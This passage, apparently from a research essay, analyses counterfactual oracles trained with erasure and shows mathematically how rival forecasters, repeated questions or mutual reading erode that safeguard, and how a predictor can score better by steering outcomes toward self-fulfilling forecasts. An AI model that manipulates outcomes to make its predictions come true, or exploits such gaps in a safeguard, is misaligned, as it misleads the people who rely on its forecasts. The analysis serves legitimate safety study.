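Even a perfectly trained counterfactual oracle may answer a question that its readers didn't ask. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that anyone who has read the answer knows the premise "assuming I never learn this answer" to be false. If the outcome depends on what readers believe, the answer "describes the wrong world". People consult oracles in order to act on what they learn, so Heitzig doesn't want to remove the answer's influence on the outcome. Heitzig worries instead that an oracle might have several self-confirming answers and could come to choose among them for reasons of its own.

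The size of the error depends on the feedback. In the share example, the oracle publishes 30% and the share then falls 45% of the time. The road that would jam 90% of the time without a forecast jams only 45% of the time when the oracle publishes 90%, because so many drivers stay away. Drivers who trust the forecast are therefore avoiding a road that is more likely to be clear than not. It would help to label the figure as assuming that nobody reads it, but the label could also change behaviour. Shareholders who understood it might sell because they expected others to sell, and the feedback function would then differ from the one the forecaster had studied.

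LawZero, a non-profit developing a non-agentic "Scientist AI", asks its predictor a different kind of counterfactual question. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), which cites Armstrong and O'Rourke's work, proposes asking during training how probable an event would be if the system output q, for various values of q. This gives f(q), the probability that readers would actually face. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) adds that no result of deploying a prediction may feed back into the same training run, although it may be used as an ordinary observation in a later run. The paper's safety guarantee covers a single predictor.

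This approach answers Heitzig's objection but gives up an advantage of erasure. With erasure, the predictor always has a true outcome to learn from. When a forecast is published, we observe only what happened after that forecast, not what would have happened after a different one. Fornasiere and colleagues call evaluating such counterfactuals accurately an open problem, and Heitzig lists a similar difficulty as unsolved.

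### When the no-reader answer is the useful one

The objection matters little when readers barely affect the outcome, as with the weather or a forecast that only a few small investors see. It also matters less when readers need only a ranking. In the simulation, publishing raises every company's profit to 1.3 times the forecast, so the company with the highest forecast still earns the most. Armstrong and O'Rourke call a question "top answer preserving" if answering it doesn't change which answer is best.

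Warnings are a stronger case. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* observes that people who ask about future risks want predictions that defeat themselves. At the school where counsellors help any student whose forecast is below 70%, no single public forecast was correct. Suppose a student gets no extra help when there is no forecast, and has a 60% chance without it. An erasure-trained predictor forecasts 60%, the counsellors step in, and the student's chance rises to 80%. The forecast no longer matches the student's chance, but it led the counsellors to help a student who needed it. A no-reader forecast also avoids the problem of the newspaper and the bank run, where three different forecasts were correct, because there is only one expected outcome on days when the forecast is erased.

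An auditor also lacks that number when a forecaster's published record looks perfect. Stuart Armstrong (2019), in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, showed that erasure can work without a reward if a sequence predictor receives a special symbol whenever an erasure occurs. Comparing its predictions with and without the symbol then shows how manipulative a forecast could be. In the share example, the two predictions would be 0.3 and 0.6. Heitzig's own proposal reports a range of values, and in simple cases one end of that range is still the no-reader figure.

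An auditor can make a similar comparison from the firm's records alone. If the share price falls on 30% of erased days and 45% of the days when the firm publishes 0.3, then publishing raises the chance of a fall by 15 percentage points. Because the erased days are chosen at random, as in a clinical trial, they don't differ systematically from the others. A firm that withheld one daily forecast in five would need about a year of records for a difference of that size to reach two standard errors.

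## What the safeguard misses when other predictors keep publishing

When one firm withholds its forecast, traders still act on its rivals' forecasts, and this affects the closing price that the firm's grader records. The erased days used to train the firm's predictor are therefore free only of that predictor's own influence.

Armstrong and O'Rourke foresaw a version of this problem. They warn users who get no answer from one oracle, because of an erasure, not to put the same question to a second. Call the two oracles' erasures E₁ and E₂. The first oracle trains on every occasion when E₁ happens, whatever the second is doing, so its best answer is

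o₁ = 𝔼(F | E₁).

Users want 𝔼(F | E₁, E₂), the expected value of F when nobody reads either answer. This differs from 𝔼(F | E₁), the expected value when nobody reads the first answer, if people read the second answer and act on it.

Suppose investors in the company that earns 6 without a forecast keep a second oracle in reserve and consult it only when the first one's answer is withheld. The reserve oracle trains on occasions with no forecast, so it learns to predict 6. But on nearly all of the first oracle's training occasions, investors read that forecast of 6 and the profit rises to 7.8, so the first oracle learns to predict close to 7.8. With two oracles in reserve it would learn to predict about 8.9, and with four about 9.9. Each additional reserve moves the first oracle's forecast closer to 10.5, a rise that erasure should have prevented.

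A single owner can follow the warning by not keeping a reserve, but rival firms can't, because nobody controls all of the forecasts. If two firms each withhold 1% of their daily forecasts, chosen separately and at random, both will withhold on the same day about once in 10,000 trading days, or roughly once every forty years.

### Oracles that learn from one another

In 2019 a commenter on Wei Dai's post about counterfactual oracles suggested that several groups might each build a stock market oracle that uses erasure. Unless the groups coordinated their random draws, every oracle would train on days when traders had read the others' answers. The oracles would learn from one another and could end up making manipulative predictions. Wei Dai vaguely agreed and asked for a specific example. The commenter offered only the familiar one of a self-fulfilling prediction that a share price will fall,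 and admitted to not having much of a model of manipulative predictions.

Rubi and Johannes give a similar example, in which OpenAI and DeepMind each ask their own counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle predicts as if nobody will see its own answer but people will see the other oracle's. If either answer is not a fixed point, the other oracle adjusts to that answer's effects, and the adjustments stop only at a fixed point. They add that removing one oracle from a large group hardly affects the group, so hiding one oracle's answer achieves almost nothing. They don't calculate how large the group has to be.

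Forecasters often share a target in this way. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) gives the example of commute times, which depend on the routes several navigation apps recommend. In its general setting, the data each player observes depends on the models all the players have deployed. If one app withheld its recommendations for a day, the other apps' recommendations would still affect traffic.

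### Several forecasters for one company

Armstrong and O'Rourke simulated only one oracle, but their profit rule extends easily to several and gives the example Wei Dai wanted. In their simulation, publishing a forecast p changed a company's profit from b to 0.7b + 0.6p, so the forecast added 0.6p − 0.3b.

Now suppose n firms forecast the same profit and have equal influence on it, so that a firm publishing p adds (0.6p − 0.3b)/n to the profit. If all n firms publish the same p, the profit is 0.7b + 0.6p, as before. Each firm withholds each forecast with probability e, independently of the others, and trains only on the cases where it withheld its own forecast.

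On those occasions the firm itself adds nothing, while each of the other n − 1 firms publishes with probability 1 − e. If the others all forecast p, the company's expected profit is

b + r(0.6p − 0.3b), where r = (1 − e)(n − 1)/n.

The number r is the remaining influence, the share of all forecasters' influence on the outcome that is still active when one predictor's forecast is erased. The firm learns to forecast this expected profit. The other firms are in the same position, so in equilibrium they all forecast the same p:

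p = b + r(0.6p − 0.3b).

Moving the terms in p to the left gives p(1 − 0.6r) = b(1 − 0.3r), and therefore

p = b(1 − 0.3r)/(1 − 0.6r).

A lone firm has r = 0 and learns b, the undisturbed profit. As r approaches 1, the forecast approaches 1.75b, the value it would settle at if nobody used erasure. The table gives the results for the company with b = 6 when each firm withholds 1% of its forecasts.

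| Firms | Remaining influence | Forecast each firm learns | Profit when all publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 6.00 | 7.80 |
| 2 | 0.495 | 7.27 | 8.56 |
| 10 | 0.891 | 9.45 | 9.87 |
| 100 | 0.980 | 10.28 | 10.37 |
| Any number, no erasure | – | 10.50 | 10.50 |

Two firms might reach 7.27 as follows. Both start by forecasting 6, having studied only records from before anyone published forecasts. On the occasions when the first firm is silent, the second usually publishes its 6, which raises the average profit to 6.89. The first firm learns 6.89, and the second learns the same number in the same way. Once both publish 6.89, their erased records average 7.16, and after another round 7.23. (Whether such a process always settles down is a separate question.)

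With two firms, the forecast moves 28% of the way from the undisturbed 6 to the unprotected 10.5, and with ten it moves 77%. Rubi and Johannes are therefore nearly right about large groups, but two equal firms still get most of the benefit of erasure. The calculation also qualifies their claim that only fixed points are equilibria. When two firms publish 7.27, the company earns 8.56, so 7.27 isn't a fixed point of the public's response. Each firm has learned to allow for its rival's half of the influence but not its own.

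Withholding more forecasts helps, but only at a high rate. If each of ten firms withheld 20% of its forecasts, they would learn 8.28. To stay within 10% of the undisturbed profit, each would have to withhold about 70%.

As the safeguard weakens, the firms look more accurate. A lone firm's published forecast misses the profit by 1.8, so users can at least see that forecasts affect profits. With a hundred firms all publishing, the miss is 0.09. An auditor who compares one firm's erased occasions with its published ones would also be misled, because that comparison measures only the firm's own effect. With ten firms, that effect is 0.39, while the ten forecasts together raise the profit by 3.87, from 6 to 9.87.

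### Why no firm is steering

None of these firms gains by influencing the profit. Nobody reads a firm's forecast on the occasions used to train it, so the firm, like a lone oracle, can raise its score only by forecasting those occasions more accurately. All three of Wei Dai's requirements for a counterfactual oracle also hold. Yet the forecasts still keep the profit well above 6, so the equilibrium is manipulative even though no firm is acting as a manipulator.

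A firm's published forecasts still affect its later training data through its rivals. If one of two firms permanently published a forecast one unit higher, the values in its rival's erased records would rise by about 0.3, and the rival would raise its own forecast by the same amount. The values in the first firm's erased records would then rise by about 0.09. A predictor that planned across many episodes could exploit this, but training that scores each episode separately doesn't reward doing so.

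*The Reflexivity Threshold* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) studies several learners that retrain on data they have jointly affected. Its matrix records how strongly each learner's model can move every learner's best response, with each learner's effect on itself on the diagonal. For ten equal firms without erasure, all hundred entries would be 0.06. Erasure sets the ten diagonal entries to zero and, at a rate of 1%, leaves the other ninety almost unchanged. It removes half the influence when there are two firms, but only a hundredth when there are a hundred.

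Being small affects a forecaster much as erasure does, since both lead it to treat the outcome as something it can't change. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if every trader in a prediction market has little weight, the market's equilibrium forecast is close to a fixed point. They see this as an advantage of such markets, because the forecasts are accurate and no trader chooses among fixed points. But a firm uses erasure to avoid fixed points that forecasts have created, and a crowd of small forecasters ends up close to such a point.

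### How many firms can sustain a bank run

The company's profit shifts as soon as there is a second firm. When the public's response has several fixed points, as in Oesterheld and colleagues' example of a bank run, the safeguard can instead hold completely until the number of firms passes some threshold, and then fail.

Their function was f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9), with fixed points at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. Suppose n firms forecast the chance of a run and depositors respond to the average, counting any missing forecast as 0.1. Without any forecasts, the chance of a run is then 10%. Erasures are so rare that two firms' forecasts are almost never missing at once.

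If the other firms publish p on a day when one firm is silent, the average that depositors respond to is

m = ((n − 1)p + 0.1)/n.

This is slightly below p, and rearranging gives the gap as p − m = (m − 0.1)/(n − 1). The silent firm's records show a run with probability f(m), so in equilibrium p = f(m). Write k for the coefficient 1.5. Subtracting m from both sides gives

(m − 0.1)/(n − 1) = k(m − 0.1)(m − 0.6)(0.9 − m).

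One solution is m = 0.1, where every firm forecasts 0.1. For any other solution we can divide by m − 0.1, which leaves

1/(n − 1) = k(m − 0.6)(0.9 − m).

The product (m − 0.6)(0.9 − m) is largest halfway between 0.6 and 0.9, where it equals 0.15² = 0.0225. A second equilibrium therefore needs

n ≥ 1 + 1/(0.0225k).

For k = 1.5, the right-hand side is 30.6. With up to thirty firms, the only equilibrium is the calm one, where everyone forecasts 0.1. With thirty-one, two more equilibria appear, at about 0.75 and 0.79. The one at 0.75 is unstable, like the newspaper's forecast of 0.6, but the one at 0.79 is stable. If all thirty-one firms publish 0.79, a run follows 81% of the time.

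This happens because panic barely sustains itself in this example. When the average forecast is between 0.6 and 0.9, the real probability exceeds it by at most 2.2 percentage points. Depositors count a silent firm as 0.1, which lowers the average. If the other firms forecast 0.79, the average falls by 2.3 points in a group of thirty and 2.2 in a group of thirty-one. In groups of up to thirty, this drop is large enough to make every firm's erased days calmer than its rivals forecast, so the forecasts fall.

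The number thirty-one is specific to this example. A larger k makes depositors move more sharply away from 0.6, towards calm or panic. At k = 2.5, nineteen firms are enough for a stable high equilibrium.

Even below the limit, protection can take many rounds to take effect. If ten firms all start at 0.9 and retrain together, their forecasts fall below 0.5 within eight rounds. Thirty firms need more than a hundred rounds, because near 0.78 each round lowers their forecasts by only about 0.05 percentage points.

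### Which equilibrium the firms reach

The high equilibrium can exist without the firms ever reaching it. Heitzig analyses a procedure that starts from the outcome expected without a forecast and repeatedly replaces the forecast with the outcome it would produce. If higher forecasts never lower the outcome, the procedure ends at the stable fixed point on the same side of any unstable one as the starting point. In Heitzig's example, a founder asks an oracle about a start-up's chance of success. The self-confirming answers are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9, of which 0.8 is unstable. Without a forecast, the chance is 0.4. Because this is below 0.8, the revisions fall to 0.1 instead of rising to 0.9.

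The same reasoning applies to the bank. With thirty-one firms, any shared starting forecast below about 0.75 leads back to 0.1. With a hundred firms, the dividing line drops to 0.63 and the high equilibrium is 0.88. Firms that begin with records from before anyone published forecasts still start at 0.1 and stay there, even though adding firms has made panic possible.

Something else has to lift the forecasts above 0.75. Suppose evidence of fraud raises the chance of a run to 80% for long enough that all thirty-one firms learn it from their erased days. They correctly forecast 0.8. If the fraud story then turns out to be false, depositors no longer have an independent reason to run, but the forecasts are already above 0.75 and settle at 0.79. With ten firms, the effect of the same scare on the forecasts would fade after a few rounds of retraining.

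### What readers do about a missing forecast

Both calculations assume that a silent firm's share of the influence disappears for the day. This is plausible if each firm has its own customers, who trade on its forecast and do nothing without one. It is less plausible for depositors who follow the news, because someone who has seen thirty alarming forecasts is unlikely to be reassured when one more firm publishes nothing.

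If readers average whatever forecasts they can find, one of two firms has all of the influence when the other is silent. In the company example, the remaining influence rises from 0.495 to 0.99, and two firms are enough to push the forecast to 10.39. In the bank example, a run appears in a silent firm's records with probability f(p), where p is its rival's forecast, so 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 are all equilibria again with only two firms. Rubi and Johannes are right that hiding one answer achieves almost nothing in these cases.

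The assumption that depositors treat silence as calm matters more than the number of firms. If it holds and each firm withholds more than about 3.3% of its forecasts, the missing forecasts lower the average so much that no number of firms can sustain the high equilibrium. If depositors ignore silence, withholding forecasts at the same rate has almost no effect.

The calculations also assume that the total influence of all forecasts is fixed, as if each new firm took readers from the others. New firms might bring new readers instead. Suppose each firm has the full effect of the original oracle, regardless of the others. With two firms and rare erasures, each firm trains on occasions when its own forecast is erased and its rival's has full effect. Both learn to forecast 10.5, and the company earns 15 when both publish. With three firms there is no equilibrium above zero. When all the forecasts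 rise by one unit, profit rises by 1.2 on the occasions when one firm's forecast is erased, so the forecasts keep rising until something outside the profit rule stops them.

### Unequal firms and negative feedback

Firms rarely have equal influence. If one firm has 90% of the influence and another has 10%, the influence that remains while a firm is silent is about 10% for the leader and 90% for the follower. The leader then learns to forecast 6.29 and the follower 7.77. Erasure protects the leader's forecast well, because little else moves the profit while the leader is silent, but it hardly protects the follower's. When both publish, the profit is 8.06, not much above the 7.8 that a lone oracle would produce. A market with one dominant forecaster is therefore closer to the case that erasure was designed for, although that forecaster also has the most power to steer the outcome if it abandons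 the safeguard.

Negative feedback changes the consequences. Take the road that jams 90% of the time without forecasts, but only 45% of the time when a lone app trained with erasure forecasts 90%. If several apps split the influence equally, each learns

p = 0.9/(1 + 0.5r).

At an erasure rate of 1%, two apps publishing together each forecast a 72% chance of a jam. With ten apps, each forecasts 62%, and the road jams 59% of the time. The other apps have undermined the safeguard because nobody learns that the chance would be 90% without forecasts. But drivers get a more accurate forecast, and the road is clearer than it would be if no app published. The failure of erasure is worrying mainly when feedback is positive, because each firm's training data then carries its rivals' influence in the direction they were already pushing outcomes.

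### What a predictor knows about its rivals

The simulated network's only input is which company it has to forecast. A predictor that was also told which rivals were silent could do better. With ten firms and 1% erasure, at least one rival is silent on about 9% of a firm's erased occasions, and the company earns slightly less then. A predictor could measure that difference and extrapolate to the case where all nine rivals are silent. That is a long extrapolation, because two or more rivals are silent on fewer than 1% of the firm's erased occasions, and the response to total silence may not follow the same trend.

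The Scientist AI that Bengio and colleagues propose would have some of this information. Its training data separates claims from established facts and records which person or organisation made each claim. A rival's forecast could therefore be included as a claim, and the Scientist AI could model its effects. However, the paper leaves to future work whether the Scientist AI's safety properties hold when several such predictors interact.

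When several forecasts would each be self-fulfilling, Bengio and colleagues have a separate layer of code choose among them by written rules that people can audit, such as preferring the one with the lowest predicted risk of harm. In the bank example, a lone forecaster could use such a rule to publish a 0.1 chance of a run instead of 0.9, and depositors would stay calm. But if thirty other firms are publishing 0.79 and a thirty-first publishes 0.1, the chance of a run is still 79%, so the thirty-first firm's forecast is badly wrong and has hardly helped the bank.

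### Predictors that read one another

Predictors can influence one another while making forecasts, as well as during training, when each firm learns from outcomes its rivals have affected. A developer might try to prevent self-fulfilling forecasts by building a predictor that has no knowledge of itself. But according to an argument on a forum, two such predictors can still move step by step towards a fixed point if each receives the other's latest forecast.

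Suppose two predictors each have half the influence on the share that has a 30% chance of falling without forecasts. If the first publishes 30%, the second calculates that this forecast raises the chance to 37.5% and publishes that. The first then revises its forecast to 39.4%, and so on until both reach 40%. Neither predictor accounts for its own effect, so when both publish 40%, the share falls half the time. Two erasure-trained predictors would also settle at about 40%, but they would need many days of results. Predictors that read each other's forecasts can reach 40% in a morning without new training data, so a safeguard that only selects training days does not prevent this.

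A stronger version of the argument requires only that one predictor treat the other as always right. Suppose the first predictor forecasts by composing a story about the future and revising it until it seems plausible. If the trusted predictor is wrong in the story, the story seems implausible, so the first predictor revises the imagined forecast to match the events. But the new forecast changes what people in the story do, so the events need revising too. The revisions can stop once the imagined forecast leads to the events it predicts. The argument's proponent doubted that this would always happen, because fixing one part of the story may make another less plausible. The argument also depends on this way of searching for forecasts, which a network trained to output a single probability might not use.

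A lone firm can create a similar problem for itself. Rubi and Johannes expect users to ask an important question repeatedly, perhaps in different words. If the firm withholds one answer but has published the others, those published answers affect the outcome as rivals' forecasts would. If it publishes five versions of the profit forecast with equal influence and draws a separate erasure for each, it will learn 8.72, as five firms would.

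One response is to ask every predictor what would happen if nobody read any forecast. In the discussion under *Oracle paper*, a commenter suggested a similar assumption for a single oracle, that all its future answers would go unread. The reply was that so many erasures in a row would be very improbable and would probably make the user frustrated and behave oddly, and the oracle would base all its answers on that world. If five firms each independently withhold 1% of their forecasts, all five withhold forecasts on the same day only once in ten billion days, so none of them could learn from experience what happens on such a day.

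Rubi and Johannes consider going further by asking the oracle to forecast a world without oracles. If that world lacks only the oracle answering the question, people there have good reason to build another, and the oracle has to predict what the replacement would forecast. They conclude that the imagined world must be one where oracles can't exist, and that nobody yet knows how to train a predictor to forecast it.

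## Whether repeated retraining settles down

Two firms that first forecast a profit of 6 and retrain on their erased records get close to their equilibrium of 7.27 within a few rounds. If investors reacted more strongly to forecasts, each round could instead take the firms further from any equilibrium. Multi-agent performative prediction, a branch of machine learning theory, studies when this happens. It considers n models that jointly determine the data their owners see. In each round the owners collect new data, fit new models to it and deploy them, which changes the data for the next round.

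### The condition for a single learner

In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) proved the basic result for one model. Retraining converges to a single performatively stable model if

εβ/γ < 1.

Here ε is the most the data distribution can shift when the model changes by one unit. The loss measures the learner's error. β is how strongly a shift in the data can change the slope of the loss, and γ is the loss's minimum curvature. If the loss curves sharply, its lowest point moves only a little when the data shift.

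For a forecaster that publishes one number and uses the quadratic score, β and γ cancel, and the condition becomes that the absolute value of f's slope never exceeds some fixed limit below 1. The share's feedback function has a slope of 0.5, so each refit halves the distance to the fixed point of 0.6. The feedback function for the road that jams with probability 1 − p has a slope of −1, so the road's forecasts alternated between 0.3 and 0.7 forever.

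Data that the forecast can't affect make convergence easier. *Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) shows that if at least a share α of the data is unaffected, the left side of the condition is multiplied by 1 − α. With a slope of 1.2, a forecaster that retrained only on outcomes from occasions when its forecast was published would diverge. If a fifth of its data came from occasions when nobody read the forecast, the slope would be multiplied by 0.8, giving 0.96, and the forecaster would converge, though slowly. For a lone forecaster that trains only on such occasions, the result is zero, and with enough data it needs only one refit.

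### Several learners with shared data

*Multiplayer Performative Prediction* (Narang, Faulkner and colleagues, 2022) extended the theory to n players, such as mapping apps whose forecasts all influence travel times. The players can also have different data. *Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction* (Zhang, Hou and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of a bank that tightens its loan criteria, which sends more applicants to other banks and changes the population their models face.

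Let εᵢ be the most that player i's data can shift when the whole list of models changes by one unit, and let γ now be the minimum curvature for all players together. Narang and colleagues combine the players' separate ratios into one number:

R = √(Σᵢ (βᵢεᵢ/γ)²).

If R is below 1, there is exactly one stable equilibrium, and each round of retraining multiplies the distance to it by at most R. With one player, requiring R to be below 1 is the same as the earlier condition.

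If equal firms share a fixed total influence, and the outcome responds to their average forecast with slope c, then R = c however many firms there are. If each new firm adds influence of its own, R grows in proportion to the number of firms.

Narang and colleagues also study Nash equilibria, in which no player could do better by changing its model, even counting the effect of that change on its own data. Their guarantee of a unique Nash equilibrium requires stricter conditions. R must be below ½, and the players' effects on the data must satisfy a monotonicity condition. In their example of election forecasters, the monotonicity condition holds if rivals' effects on the vote margin are small compared with each forecaster's own.

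Ordinary retraining doesn't find a Nash equilibrium, because it doesn't account for the player's own effect on the data. To find one, a player has to know that effect, estimate it, or try out different models and compare their scores, which can be extremely slow. With erasure, a player's forecast has no effect on the occasions that count towards its score, so the stable equilibrium of players that train this way is also a Nash equilibrium for those scores.

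### From convergence to chaos

Forecasts that don't converge may do something more complicated than alternate or grow. In *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, Piliouras and Yu (2022) imagine hedge funds that predict the same price from the same data. Each fund's model is a set of weights that add up to 1. The price moves against the funds' predictions (negative feedback), and each fund's influence depends on its capital. After every round, the funds adjust their weights to reduce their error, and the size of the adjustment depends on a learning rate η.

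For given levels of influence, the funds converge to the stable point if their learning rates are small enough and some technical conditions hold. But for any fixed learning rate they share, there is a limit to their total influence L, which Piliouras and Yu call a carrying capacity. They prove that the system is chaotic beyond this limit, even with only two weights per model. This means there are uncountably many starting points such that the paths from any two of them repeatedly come arbitrarily close together and separate again. Raising total influence causes this change, whether the influence belongs to one large fund or many small ones. A lower learning rate raises the limit but doesn't remove it.

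In the simulation, the stable weight on one of two inputs is 0.7, and the funds overshoot it by an amount that depends on η(1 + L). With a learning rate η of 0.05 and a total influence L of 14, a starting weight of 0.2 is followed by 1.00, 0.84, 0.39, 0.98 and 0.47. Differentiating the update rule shows that the weights stop converging to 0.7 once η(1 + L) exceeds about 0.48, or L exceeds about 8.5 at this learning rate. If fourteen equal funds shared the influence of 14, erasure would hardly help. Each fund would still train on the market's reaction to the other thirteen, so η(1 + L) would fall only from 0.75 to 0.70.

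Chaotic forecasts never become consistent with one another, so they aren't a manipulative equilibrium. They can still harm people who rely on the price, because the forecasts alone make it move erratically.

### The reflexivity matrix

A single number such as R hides which predictors influence which. Mahrous and Di Pietro keep this information in their matrix of influences, which they call the reflexivity matrix, Γ. Its entry in row i and column j is

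Γᵢⱼ = aᵢⱼ/μᵢ,

where aᵢⱼ is the most that a one-unit change in predictor j's model can change the slope of predictor i's loss, and μᵢ is the curvature of that loss. The entry is therefore an upper limit on how far predictor j can move predictor i's best response.

If every predictor's forecast is slightly off, multiplying the list of errors by Γ gives an upper limit on the errors after one round of retraining, and multiplying again gives the limit after two. In the long run, these limits shrink or grow each round by a factor called the spectral radius of Γ. Mahrous and Di Pietro prove that if the spectral radius is below 1, there is exactly one stable equilibrium and retraining converges to it from any starting point.

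The proof also covers firms that don't retrain at the same time. It defines the distance from equilibrium as the largest error of any one predictor, after suitable weighting. A firm that retrains alone can't increase this distance, and the distance has shrunk by the time every firm has retrained.

The matrix can guarantee convergence in some cases where R can't. If nine forecasters form a ring and each influences only the next one, with strength 0.5, an error halves at every step and the spectral radius is 0.5. But R is 1.5, because it adds up all nine influences as if they could reinforce one another at once.

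Real retraining uses limited data, so each round adds some error. Zhang and colleagues show that the uncertainty in one round's estimates depends on the uncertainty in all the rounds before it. Mahrous and Di Pietro show that if each round adds an error of at most η, the forecasts end up within about η/(1 − radius) of the equilibrium. (This η is an error, not a learning rate.) The accumulated error can reach about 2.5 times the largest single-round error at a radius of 0.6, and 25 times at 0.96.

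Mahrous and Di Pietro's negative result for spectral radii above 1 is narrower than the phrase "phase transition" in their title might suggest. They construct one family of examples with spectral radius 1 + ε, in which all the feedback runs along a single direction and the observations are very noisy. The learners don't know which of two environments they are in, and the two environments have equilibria that are far apart. Every learning method then accumulates losses in proportion to time, even if the learners share all their observations. The proof covers only about 1/(2ε) rounds, which is about six rounds for a radius of 1.08. It shows that no guarantee can cover every system with a radius above 1, but many such systems may still settle. Mahrous and Di Pietro also say that a radius above 1 "alone does not diagnose instability".

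### What erasure does to the matrix

Mahrous and Di Pietro don't consider erasure, but its effect is easy to calculate from their matrix Γ. Suppose k equal predictors forecast the same quantity, and raising all their forecasts by one unit raises the outcome by c. Under the quadratic score, each predictor's best response is the average outcome in its training data. Without erasure, every entry of Γ is c/k. Every row adds up to c and no entry is negative, so the spectral radius is also c.

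Rare erasures set the diagonal entries to zero and leave the others almost unchanged. Each row now sums to c(k − 1)/k, where (k − 1)/k is the remaining influence, and this sum is the new spectral radius.

With c = 0.6, as in Armstrong and O'Rourke's simulation, retraining converges with or without erasure. If investors reacted twice as strongly, a forecast of p would add 1.2p − 0.6b to the profit b that the company would have earned anyway. Without erasure, even a lone forecaster's predictions would then rise without limit. The table shows the effect of rare erasures in this case when b = 6.

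| Equal firms | Spectral radius with erasure | Where the forecasts go, starting from 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Stay at 6 |
| 2 | 0.60 | Settle at 10.5 |
| 5 | 0.96 | Settle at 78 |
| 6 | 1.00 | Rise by 3 every round |
| 10 | 1.08 | Rise faster every round |

Erasure therefore stabilises up to five firms that would otherwise diverge. Narang and colleagues' condition would guarantee this only for up to three, because erasure reduces R less than it reduces the spectral radius. The divergence with six or more firms follows from the profit rule. Mahrous and Di Pietro's negative result doesn't apply here, because every matrix in their family has at least one nonzero diagonal entry.

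Erasure is more effective when one predictor dominates. Suppose one firm has 90% of the influence and another has 10%, again with c = 1.2. The leader can move the follower's best response by 1.08 units, while the follower can move the leader's by 0.12. The spectral radius is the square root of the product of these two numbers, 0.36, compared with 0.6 for two equal firms. The leader settles on a forecast of 6.9 and the follower on 10.2. When both publish, the company earns 11.0, compared with 15 if the firms were equal.

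Errors can grow at first even when the radius is small. If the leader's forecast is one unit too high, the follower's will be 1.08 units too high after the next round. The error drops to 0.13 only when it returns to the leader. Mahrous and Di Pietro also found, in a simulation with a hundred predictors, that errors grew at first even though the radius was below 1.

In a real market, someone would have to estimate these influences, which is difficult because the same news can move both a firm's forecast and its rivals' data. Random erasures would help separate the effect of the forecast from that of the news.

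### How cautious the guarantee is

In the bank run, the feedback function is steepest near p = 0.53, where its slope is about 1.245. If depositors count a missing forecast as 0.1, the spectral radius for n equal firms with erasure is 1.245(n − 1)/n, which is 0.996 for five firms and 1.04 for six. The theorem therefore guarantees a single equilibrium for at most five firms, although a second one doesn't appear until there are thirty-one.

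The theorem is inconclusive for groups of six to thirty because it assumes that f is at its steepest everywhere. Retraining still leads these groups to the calm forecast of 0.1. The slope of f is only 0.4 near the calm equilibrium, and it exceeds 1 only for average forecasts between about 0.3 and 0.77.

Using the local slope instead shows what happens near each equilibrium. With thirty-one firms, the radius is 0.39 at the calm equilibrium, 1.03 at the unstable one and 0.97 at the one where a run is likely. Small errors shrink quickly near the calm equilibrium but by only about 3% a round near the run equilibrium, so a modest shock during a run could push the forecasts past the unstable equilibrium and back towards the calm one.

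### Learners that settle on average

In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo avoid these limits on influence by requiring a weaker kind of stability. A learner's regret is its total loss minus the total loss of the best single model, chosen in hindsight on the same data. A no-regret algorithm makes the average regret per round shrink towards zero on any data. They prove that if every player uses such an algorithm, the mixture of all their past models is stable, meaning that on average over the rounds so far, no player would have done noticeably better with any one fixed model. This holds for any number of players and any strength or form of influence, as long as losses are bounded.

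At the school where counsellors help students with forecasts below 70%, no single forecast is correct. A forecaster that refits to the latest year alone will alternate between 60% and 80% forever. One that starts at 60% and refits to its whole record will forecast 60, 80, 70, 66.7, 70, 68 and 70%, then stay close to 70%, sometimes just below the cutoff and sometimes exactly on it. No fixed forecast would have fitted that record better than 70%.

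Refitting to all the data so far is a no-regret method for losses such as this one. For a single probability scored by squared error, Farina and Perdomo's bound implies an average regret below 0.008 after a thousand rounds. Gradient descent, which adjusts a model in small steps, is also a no-regret method if the steps shrink over time. Piliouras and Yu's funds keep the same learning rate however much data they have seen, which helps to explain why they can behave so differently.

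Farina and Perdomo settle for a mixture because finding a single stable model is PPAD-hard when influence is strong. This means it is in general at least as hard as computing the fixed points that Brouwer's theorem guarantees.

The result also applies to firms that use erasure, because it lets a player's data depend on the models in any way, even if the player's own model has no effect on it. But the stable mixture is drawn from the firms' joint history, so to reproduce it they would all have to deploy their models from the same randomly chosen round, which independent owners have no way of arranging. The theorem also doesn't imply that the forecasts stop moving, or that they stay near the values they would have had without feedback. Suppose the ten firms whose forecasts kept rising are not allowed to forecast a profit above 100. They end up at 100 and stay there, because their erased records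 show even higher profits, so no permitted forecast would fit the records better.

### Stable forecasts can still do harm

Each of the five firms that settled at 78 has a forecast that matches its erased records, even though the company would have earned 6 without any forecasts. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recommend a simple check for stability, which is to collect data under current conditions, fit a new model and see whether it does better than the existing one. These firms would pass, as would the thirty-one firms sustaining a bank run, because the check uses no data from any other conditions.

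A stable model may not even perform well for its owner. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) describes a problem with exactly one stable model, which is also the worst possible model once its effect on the data is taken into account. In a simple version, a model is a number θ between −1 and 1, and the data take the value 0.75θ. The loss is θ²/2 minus θ times the data value. Each refit multiplies θ by 0.75, so retraining always converges to 0, as the theory predicts. The loss there is 0, which is the worst result because deploying any other θ gives a loss of −0.25θ².

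However, the learner's own score is the wrong standard for safety. In the share example, retraining moves the forecast from 0.3 to 0.6, and a forecaster that learned to account for its own influence would move it to 1.0.

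## When a predictor gains by steering the outcome

In the share example, publishing 1.0 earns a better score than publishing the accurate 0.6, because a proper scoring rule pays more for predictable events. This is true even for forecasters who are always honest. One that honestly reports a probability p has an expected quadratic score of

G(p) = −p(1 − p),

which is −0.25 for a coin toss, −0.09 for an event with a 90% chance and 0 for a certainty. When forecasts don't affect events, this only means that some questions are easier than others. But a forecaster whose answer can change the event can make its own question easier.

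### Accuracy against predictability

Oesterheld and colleagues start from a known result, that every proper scoring rule for a yes-or-no event has the form

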